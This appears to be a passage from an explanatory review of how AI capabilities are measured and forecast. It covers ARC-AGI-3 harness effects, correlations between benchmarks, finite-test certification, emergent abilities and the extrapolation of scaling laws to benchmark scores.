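Extra reasoning made a large but inconsistent difference on the standard harness, where Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. It hardly mattered on the harness with OpenAI's memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning on that harness than with maximum reasoning on the standard one. The article also corrects a comparison that spread widely after the launch, between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, because those scores come from different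 harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for models released within a few months of each other.

### What the model remembers between moves

OpenAI had examined the harness's effect in July, while trying to work out why Sol did so badly. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and had the model continue from a summary when the conversation grew too long. With both changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

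The second harness in the September test makes the same two changes. Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* argue that Astra's record scores reflect heavily optimized prompts rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize's description gives little support to this, because the second harness preserves the model's reasoning and adds no hints about the games. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly. Memory also can't fully explain the 99.9% score, since Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kind of help, though that was on the public games and in OpenAI's own test.

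The lower score, from the standard harness, also reflects how well the model decides what to put in its notes so that it can continue without its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Which score a forecaster should use depends on how people will run the model. A company that deploys Astra with its memory features should expect behaviour closer to that on the second harness.

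Other systems get much more help from outside the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists agents from July 2026 that combine a language model with a program for playing unfamiliar games. One agent writes a model of the game in Python, checks it and uses it to plan. It scored 99.0% on the public games. Another, which scored 99.9%, must show that a proposed rule fits everything recorded so far before acting on it. People supplied the strategy of forming a rule, testing it and planning with it. The builders could also study the public games during development, and ARC Prize has not verified the scores. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how the language model would do alone.

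Astra did some of this without being told to. In its notes on one game, it invented a shorthand for the lengths of coloured mechanisms and the order in which to change them. In a separate test with code tools, it wrote a maze solver for the game with guards, then added programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. People had provided the tools, but the programs contain a model of the environment and a planner that uses it, which the theorems on world models could not establish.

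### Practice on similar games

ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that models can't memorize them (ARC Prize, 2026). But a developer could still study the 25 public games, generate thousands more in the same style and train a model on them. The hidden games would then be new examples of a kind of task the model had already practised. ARC Prize's account of the September results doesn't discuss whether OpenAI did this.

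With its memory features and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games. The result rules out brute force, since a system that tried actions blindly would need many more than a person. But Astra's efficiency could come either from learning fast or from having played many similar games.

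Even if OpenAI did train on similar games, the model would still have to infer the rules of each hidden game, much as the regression networks could fit new hidden lists once they had been trained on enough of them. But a model that learned to infer rules from one family of games might be no better at other kinds of unfamiliar work. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed rules, clear goals and no element of chance, which makes them a narrow sample of what a model might meet elsewhere.

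An outside group could test this with games that break the pattern, such as ones with random events or an opponent who adapts. If Astra's efficiency fell to that of earlier models, practice on ARC-style games would be the more likely explanation. If it stayed near the human level, the case for a more general ability would be stronger.

### Whether scores rise together

A general capability should improve performance on many tasks at once, so researchers also examine whether benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different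 categories. A model's rank in one category is therefore a fair guide to its rank in another.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose six models, three from 2020 and three from 2025, take two tests. Every new model beats every old one on both tests, but within each generation the order on the second test is the reverse of the order on the first. The rank correlation across all six models is still 0.54, even though a buyer choosing among the 2025 models would find that the best model on one test was the worst on the other.

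Epoch AI warns that the correlations between benchmarks depend partly on which models are included. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose rankings are more likely to differ between tests. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are uncertain.

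### One component and the passage of time

Principal component analysis summarizes many correlations at once. It finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, which is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Researchers often rescale the benchmarks beforehand so that each contributes equally to the total variation. With five unrelated benchmarks, each component would account for 20% of the total. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component would account for

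(1 + 4r)/5,

which is 77% for r = 0.71 and 100% for r = 1.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied this method to 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with a typical 40% to 60% in batteries of human intelligence tests.

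He then corrected for release dates. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. This removes the tendency of later models to be better at everything, to the extent that progress was steady. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71. Both percentages describe the same 19 models, before and after the correction, although the abstract presents the change as a decline over the years. Release dates explain part of the common factor, but most of it remains after the correction.

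Krakauer has separate evidence of a decline. Among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation, compared with 77% among seven models released over the following six months. He attributes the fall to specialization, as companies began to use different designs and train more heavily for particular skills. The samples are too small to establish this, since one or two unusual models could change the figure substantially. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups. As scores approach 100%, the real differences between models shrink and random variation makes up more of the remaining differences, which can lower the correlations without any specialization.

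Krakauer also reports that after he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. With five benchmarks, the average would be close to −1/4 even if no skill came at the expense of another. The first component weighted all five benchmarks about equally, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero, and if some are high, others have to be low. The average therefore doesn't support his interpretation that the general factor had hidden trade-offs, for instance between school arithmetic and advanced science. The pattern of which pairs are negative might still mean something, but the data give no firm support for a second component, since only the first was larger than chance would produce when he compared his results with randomly shuffled scores.

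### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on a much wider range of benchmarks, all from 2023 or later. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and the benchmarks it weighted heavily all had positive weights of similar size. The second component was borderline statistically significant. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer or plays a factory-building game, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness".

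The post compares two explanations for the first component. On the "deep" explanation, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves results on all of them. On the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and developers train for all of it. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both cases, but a deep ability should help with an unseen task, while a collection of separately trained abilities might not.

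Epoch AI's author regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He thinks the large sums developers spend on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, though he allows that training on such data could also transfer well to other tasks. There is also reason for caution about the components themselves, because many models had no score on many benchmarks. The analysis filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

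The reinforcement learning experiments suggest that neither explanation is entirely right. Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but the reverse did not hold.

### Separating scale from capability

A common factor could also mostly reflect model size. Larger models tend to do better on nearly every benchmark, so size alone would make scores rise together. Shared training data could have the same effect. Krakauer points out that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If a developer adds text on many subjects, a model may improve in all of them at once without using any mechanism common to them.

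Kearns tried to separate size from capability using 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 types of question, such as following a series of swaps between objects or recognizing sarcasm. The average rank correlation between models' scores on different question types was 0.64. He then estimated the expected score for each model size on each type and compared only the differences from those estimates. The average correlation fell to 0.48, so parameter count explains part of the agreement between question types, but much of it remains. Parameter count is an imperfect measure of scale, since two models of the same size may have been trained on very different amounts of text.

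In his "structured capabilities model", each language model has five unobserved capabilities. The model works in two steps:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + the model's own deviation

transformed score = weighted sum of the capabilities + measurement error

The transformation treats scores as points on an S-shaped curve, which is flat near chance, steep in the middle and flat again near full marks. A straight line would poorly fit the scores on a task that small models can't do at all and large ones do almost perfectly.

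An ordinary linear factor model with no term for model size attributed 72% of the variation that the tasks share to a single factor, which was correlated with size. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first covers tasks such as counting objects and improves in fairly small models. The second includes judgements about sarcasm and causes. The third includes keeping track of several changes in a row, which mainly the largest models can do. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an artifact of ignoring size.

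His own results, however, suggest that the S-shaped curve broke up the dominant factor and that the term for size added little. When he used the curve without that term, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, practically the same split as with it. For the debate about general ability, this means that a single large factor can appear simply because an analysis fits straight lines to scores that don't rise in straight lines.

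Kearns also tested whether the capabilities predict performance on a question type that he had left out of the analysis. He fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on that type and used it to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for his model, 1.47 for an earlier method based on principal components and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The advantage over the earlier method is not statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from one of the 19 question types. Both methods did much better than size alone, so scores on other tasks provide information about a new task that size does not. But all 19 types came from a single benchmark, so this is a mild test of transfer.

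### What a finite test can certify

People use a benchmark's limited set of questions to support claims about a whole family of tasks. According to *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026), when this is justified depends on whether the claim is about average performance or about getting every case right.

Random sampling is enough to estimate a model's average performance on a family of tasks. Testing it on about 2,050 randomly chosen questions gives its accuracy to within three percentage points with 95% confidence, even if the family contains trillions of questions. Similarly, if a model solved all of 50 games drawn at random from a collection, a tester could be 95% confident that it would solve at least 94% of that collection. The tester doesn't need to assume anything about how the model works, but does need a definite family and a way to draw from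 it at random, and nobody has a list of all possible tasks to draw from.

Developers often want to know how a model does in many settings at once, such as different hospitals or kinds of user. If the settings have nothing in common, each one needs its own sample, and 100 settings take about 100 times as many questions. If they overlap, a tester can draw one common sample and reweight it for each setting. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of questions then needs to grow only in proportion to

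(1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε²,

where m is the number of settings, ε is the permitted error and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. V measures how badly the best common sample covers the individual settings. If each setting uses a different half of one shared pool of questions, V is at most 1. Adding more settings of this kind then increases the cost very slowly, because m appears only inside the logarithm.

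Claims about rules are much harder to certify, because saying that a model can add usually means that it gets every sum right. Two numbers of up to 20 binary digits, which covers the numbers up to about a million, can be added in 2⁴⁰ ways, or roughly 1.1 trillion. If a model gets all of these sums right except for one unbroken block of about 275,000 in numerical order, a tester who doesn't know where the block is could try a million sums and still miss it at least three times out of four. Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds however the tester chooses the questions. It applies even if the tester knows that the model is a fairly small circuit, because a small circuit can contain such an exception.

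The block makes up one in four million sums, so for most purposes the model can add. The result matters when rare failures are costly or when an adversary can look for them. It also matters for unseen tasks, because a model may fail on a whole kind of case that is rare or absent in the test, like the committee's missing patterns, but common in later use.

Knowing a model's structure can make it possible to certify the model. Suppose a tester knows that a model computes the parity of some of its input bits, but not which ones. If the model uses the wrong bits, it will give the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so twenty random questions would miss the mistake only about one time in a million. Inspecting a network could provide this kind of knowledge, for instance by showing that a model adds every column of digits with the same mechanism.

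## Predicting which abilities will appear with scale

A developer deciding whether to pay for a much larger training run would like to know what the new model will be able to do, but tests only measure models that already exist. Loss on ordinary text is easy to forecast because it falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and computation. It follows curves called scaling laws, which researchers have traced over more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on particular tasks often change much less regularly with scale.

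### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of "emergent" abilities, on which small models scored near chance and larger ones well above it. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer scored about as well as guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Because the small models' scores showed no sign of the later improvement, Wei and colleagues concluded that emergent abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models.

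Performance that stays flat as models grow can mislead experts. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes they had proposed.

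The same ability can appear at different scales in different models. Three-digit arithmetic took 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and 68 billion in Google's LaMDA, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower such figures. The large gaps in size between the tested models also make it hard to tell how suddenly an ability appeared. PaLM's score on the Word in Context benchmark jumped between a version with 62 billion parameters and one trained with about ten times as much computation, but a fairly gradual rise between the two would have looked just as sudden.

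### Ten tokens, all correct

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous metrics show smooth and predictable improvement. A common metric of the first kind is exact match, which gives a mark only if the whole answer is right.

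Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten tokens are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 is a large improvement in the underlying skill, but it adds only 11 points to the score. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95, a step half as large, adds 49 points. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would score zero about nine times out of ten, the same score as a model that had learned nothing.

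Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six of their tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were still close to chance. They still thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which do not require a long string of correct tokens. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. If a model raises the probability of the right option from 10% to 30% while a wrong option stays at 40%, its accuracy does not change.

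Schaeffer and colleagues' argument explains how steady progress can look like a sudden jump. It helps less with forecasting, because researchers can draw the smooth curve after they know the task and have the large model's results. A forecaster has to choose a smooth measure in advance, extrapolate it, and convert the result back into the score people care about. That conversion can magnify small errors. For a 100-token answer, a per-token accuracy of 0.95 gives a fully correct answer 0.6% of the time, while 0.99 gives one 37% of the time. A forecast that is off by four percentage points per token could therefore miss the ability altogether.

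Real tokens are not independent, since a model that learns to carry digits will get many of them right at once. For a user who needs the whole number to be right, a jump from 11% to 60% is a real improvement, even if accuracy on individual tokens rose smoothly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on one metric but improves continuously on a finer one. For a forecaster, whether the ability is called emergent matters less than whether anyone extrapolated the finer metric before the large model existed.

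### Thresholds in the loss

If scoring caused all the jumps, they should disappear under a continuous metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of questions in Chinese. They took models at intermediate points in training and replaced accuracy with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. With four options, a model that gives each a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and a model that is certain of the right answer scores 0.

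The probability given to the correct option and the Brier score, like accuracy, began to improve markedly only when the pretraining loss fell below a certain threshold. All-or-nothing scoring cannot explain that, but it is less clear what the models learned at the threshold. MMLU requires a model to answer with the letter of an option, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute the jumps on MMLU to learning this format. A model that knew the capital of France but had not learned what the letters were for might spread its probability evenly over A, B, C and D, which would keep all three measures at chance. The threshold could therefore be where models learn to use the letters, with much of the knowledge already in place.

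Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if it is absent in models with a higher pretraining loss and present in models with a lower one. This definition is useful because scaling laws predict the loss. If a small model gains an ability late in a long training run, a developer can estimate how much computation a larger model will need to reach the same loss on the same data, and expect the ability at about that point. This works only if some model has already shown the ability. Otherwise, the developer can forecast the loss but does not know at what loss the ability would appear.

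### Identical runs with different outcomes

Researchers usually draw a scaling curve from one training run at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with the digits written in reverse order, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

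At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, those that handled the longer numbers well and those that handled them badly, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Anyone who trains only one network at each size will probably get something close to the most common result, and so see a jump.

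Suppose the chance of learning the general solution is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive network sizes. A researcher who trains one network at each size has a 34% chance of seeing the first two fail and the last two succeed, which would put the apparent threshold between the second and third sizes. There is a 23% chance that it falls between the third and fourth sizes, and a 15% chance that it falls between the first and second. In each case the researcher would see a clean jump, even though the chance of success rises gradually with size.

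The runs still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any single token of an answer, which varies continuously, so strict scoring did not cause the clusters. There was an abrupt change with size, but it came at a much smaller size than the apparent jump. Networks with one layer never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were, though they were perfect on numbers of the lengths they had practised. A group of highly successful runs appeared once the networks had three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the skill, though most runs at that size still failed to learn it.

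Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so researchers reused existing models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most copies of the smaller model scored close to zero. With 10% MMLU questions, some copies still scored close to zero, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. When the share was above 20%, all copies scored around 25% or higher. The larger model consistently scored that high with only 10% MMLU questions.

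Here too the split appeared in a continuous measure, the loss on the correct answers. But the two clusters mostly differ in whether the models could produce a valid letter, a modest skill. The models also kept nearly all of their pretrained weights. The experiment therefore shows that relearning a lost skill can depend on chance. It is weaker evidence about how a large model first acquires a skill.

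If the same holds for large models, a single training run, whether it succeeds or fails, does not establish whether a model size is sufficient. A forecast would need to include both the chance that training finds the solution at a given size and how well the model performs if it does.

### Skills that ordinary prompts do not reveal

A score can also jump some time after the model has learned the skill. In 2024, Core Francisco Park and colleagues trained image generators on simple synthetic pictures. In one experiment, the training pictures showed large red, large blue and small red shapes, and the test was to draw a small blue one. Partway through training, the researchers could make a network draw the small blue shape by changing its internal activations, but ordinary prompts began to work only later. The network had learned to control size and colour separately before it reliably connected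 the prompt to both.

A test with ordinary prompts would have detected this skill only after it had already appeared. The same thing can happen with language models, as it did when OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing the harness.

The method used to elicit an ability can also make it seem to require a certain model size. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment with instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions so that it will follow instructions for new tasks. The technique hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion. Within months, other researchers got similar behaviour from much smaller models with a different architecture, which showed that following instructions did not require 100 billion parameters.

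Where a performance curve is flat, the model may lack the skill and need further training to acquire it. Or it may already have the skill, which could appear as soon as someone finds a better prompt or a better way to run the model. Tests of internal activations, repeated attempts and light fine-tuning can help distinguish these cases, although fine-tuning may teach the skill instead of revealing it.

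### Why larger models learn rarer tasks

None of this explains why larger models should learn tasks that smaller ones miss. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, begin with the usual formula for the loss,

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. Unlimited data would remove the last term, but a small model would still have the middle one. With the exponents that they use, α = 0.46 and β = 0.51, a model trained with the best balance of size and data has a data term about 0.9 times as large as its size term. A model about four times the size of a smaller one, trained in this way, therefore reaches a loss that the smaller one would never reach on any amount of data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula may not hold in the limit of unlimited data.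 If it does, the data must contain something that the smaller model never learns.

One study used a mixture of 32 simple regression tasks. Each task consists of many independent features, some more important than others, and a network can store only as many features as it has units. The network does best by storing the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance.

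In a simple case with two tasks, the common task makes up 99% of the examples and the rare one 1%. Each task has features of importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.01, while the common task's ninth feature has a utility of 0.99/81 ≈ 0.012 and its tenth has 0.0099. A network with nine units therefore uses all of them for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one, however long it trains. A network with ten units also learns the rare task's first feature. The nine-unit network would learn the rare task if trained on it alone.

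Complex tasks have the same disadvantage. If a task's importance is spread over a hundred weak features, each has low utility, and only a wide network will keep many of them.

Large networks can learn from examples they rarely see, and capacity alone does not explain this. Huang and colleagues attribute it to weaker interference between gradients. In a small network, each batch of common tasks changes the weights and overwrites what the last rare example taught. A large network can learn the common tasks almost completely, after which their gradients weaken and it retains some of what it learned from rare examples. To test this, they removed the rare task for a fixed number of steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, keeping the task's overall frequency the same. Small networks improved at each such batch but lost the gain before the next one, while wide networks kept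 enough of it to continue improving.

They then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted examples of two invented tasks into this text. Each task used 100 arbitrary tokens. One was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. They used half of the 10,000 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The frequency of the examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

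Larger models learned the tasks when examples appeared less often, and they did better on both practised and held-back pairs. On modular addition, only larger models that saw the task often enough showed grokking. One comparison example in every batch gave a lower loss on the task than 100 examples in every hundredth batch, although the total was the same. Huang and colleagues also measured the similarity between the update from ordinary text and the direction that would most improve the comparison task, where 0 means the two are unrelated. In the model with 20 million parameters, the similarity averaged 0.10 and fluctuated by about 0.09, so ordinary text kept disturbing the neurons used for the task. In the model with 1 billion parameters, as expected, it averaged almost exactly zero and fluctuated by only 0.02.

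The language-model experiments varied only frequency, because the researchers had no good measure of how complex a natural task is. Evidence about complexity comes from the regression tasks. The researchers also did not test models above 4 billion parameters, or models trained for much longer than usual. Even so, the account suggests that adding data for a rare task may produce an ability more efficiently than enlarging the model. In the example with two tasks, raising the rare task's share from 1% to 5% lowers the number of units needed from ten to five.

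Forecasting from this account would require knowing how often each task occurs in the training text. That is hard to measure because the same task can appear in many wordings, which is why Huang and colleagues invented their own tasks. The account also concerns tasks that are in the training data, and the held-back pairs are unseen examples of those tasks. An unseen task has a frequency of zero, so whether a model can do it depends on whether something it learned from other tasks carries over.

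### Extrapolating benchmark scores

Forecasters can avoid explaining an ability and simply extend the curve of its scores. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a short formula fits many benchmarks:

−log Q = A/C^α.

Here Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, C is the training computation, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. If α is about 0.3, ten times as much computation halves −log Q, which is the same as taking the square root of Q. Q therefore rises along an S-shaped curve, from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56% and 75% with successive tenfold increases in computation.

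This formula also fits the ten-token example. If the accuracy of a whole answer is Q = p¹⁰, then −log Q is ten times −log p. So when the accuracy per token follows the formula, the accuracy of the whole answer does too, with the same α. The score seems to jump abruptly, but −log Q plotted against scale is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points across 12 benchmarks. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, methods that first predict the loss and then convert it into accuracy had about three times the error of the direct fit, apparently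 because errors in the first step grow in the second.

These forecasts are good, but the researchers fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. If the true accuracy is 0.01%, a 200-question test will nearly always give a score of zero, which the formula cannot use because zero has no logarithm. The method can therefore predict how far an ability will improve once it has started improving, but not when an ability still at chance will begin to improve. The forecasts also apply only to a given mixture of training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on general web text alone, the scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

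### Scoring a model on an expert's solution

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) try to get a signal from models that cannot yet solve the task. They feed a model a solution written by an expert or a stronger model and record how well it predicts each token. A model that never finds a proof on its own may still give a high probability to the crucial step, given the earlier steps. From these predictions they compute 80 statistics, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five, with more weight on rare tokens or those where the model is uncertain.

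To test this as a forecast, they used saved copies of one model, OLMo-3-7B, from the first 80,000 steps of its training, and predicted its scores after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. They compared the best proxy metric, chosen from the early copies, with the loss on general text and with the amount of training computation. The errors below are in percentage points, for four of the ten benchmarks and for the average of all ten:

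| Benchmark | Proxy metric | Loss on general text | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average of ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy metric had less than half the average error of either alternative, but it was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. Patel and colleagues call it comparable on the others, which overstates its accuracy on ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. Its average error of 2.4 points can't be compared directly with the 2.0 points of the direct fits, because the benchmarks differ and the proxy metric predicted results later in a single training run, while the direct fits predicted the results of larger models. Patel and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown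 that the method works across model sizes.

Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of unseen tasks. They chose a weighted combination of the statistics using four reasoning benchmarks, then used it to rank 18 models on two other benchmarks. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the loss on general text. Expert solutions to the new benchmarks contain information about what the task requires that the loss on general text lacks. But a ranking does not show whether the best model will succeed, and the method works only if someone can already solve the task.

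### What small experiments can predict

Forecasts based on very small models would take the least compute. Training a model with 1 billion parameters takes about as much compute as 65,536 training runs with 4 million, if the data grow in proportion to the model. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models with up to 268 million. The result depended most on hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

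Small models are harder to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Bad settings in a careless series of small experiments can therefore make progress look irregular.

Distant forecasts were unreliable even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with independent samples of 128 runs at each size, and the resulting curves agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it. They diverged because a distant forecast depends mainly on the loss that no model can avoid, and small models are too far from that loss to reveal it. This affected a comparison of two transformer designs that differ in where they normalize their activations. The fit predicted that one design would eventually overtake the other if each had its own unavoidable loss, but not if they shared the same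 value.

These experiments predict loss, and predicting abilities from loss is a further step. According to earlier work that Lourie and colleagues cite, models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same loss. A developer can use this to choose the better of two designs without knowing what either will be able to do, but only if the data stay the same. On predicting scores for individual tasks, Lourie and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

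### Matching the demands of a task to a model's abilities

The methods above track scores on one benchmark as models improve. ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), developed by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, instead compares tasks with one another. It rates every question on 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular fields. A language model assigns the levels, which run from 0 to 5 and above, by following written descriptions. The researchers use a model's results on rated questions to estimate its ability on each scale, which is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A program trained on the same results then predicts whether the model will answer a new question correctly, using only the demands of that question.

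Zhou and colleagues applied this to 15 language models and 63 tasks. They report that the predictions were right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o, and that the advantage over other predictors was greatest on tasks and benchmarks not used in the fitting. The 88% figure is hard to interpret without knowing the model's own accuracy, because always predicting success for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly would be right 80% of the time. The figure also can't be compared directly with the errors above, which concern average scores, not single questions.

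ADeLe comes closest to forecasting performance on unseen tasks, because it needs only ratings of a new task, not past scores on it. It assumes that the rating scales capture what makes the task difficult. Two questions can have the same ratings even though only one resembles the model's training data, and a model that relies on a shortcut may succeed at one and fail at the other. ADeLe also describes only existing models. To predict what a larger model will do, a forecaster would first have to extrapolate its abilities, which has the same difficulties as extrapolating scores.

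### What a selection argument adds

Selection arguments also start from what tasks demand, but they support claims about what is inside a system that does well. A forecaster can therefore use them to predict a model's internal properties from its predicted score. Suppose a direct fit predicts that a model trained with five times as much computation will succeed 95% of the time at tasks like ForkWorld, where an agent without memory can succeed at most half the time. The forecaster can then predict that the model will keep track of whether the controls are swapped. The prediction of when this will happen comes entirely from the fit.

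The world-model explanation of emergent abilities also relies on what training rewards, which is not enough to predict what a particular network will learn. In the experiments with random seeds, all the networks of a given size had the same examples and the same loss function, but only some learned to add longer numbers. An argument from what training rewards applies equally to all of them, so it cannot explain the difference. The OLMo models with 20 million and 4 billion parameters also received the same inserted tasks, and what they learned depended on how often the tasks appeared and how much else competed for the same neurons.

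A task can sometimes require a network of a minimum size. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with many sequential steps may need a network with a corresponding number of layers, which is consistent with the failure of the one-layer networks to add longer numbers at any width. Models that write out their reasoning can get around such a limit by spreading the steps over many tokens. Even where the limit holds, it may be far below the scale at which training usually finds the solution, as it was for the three-layer networks.
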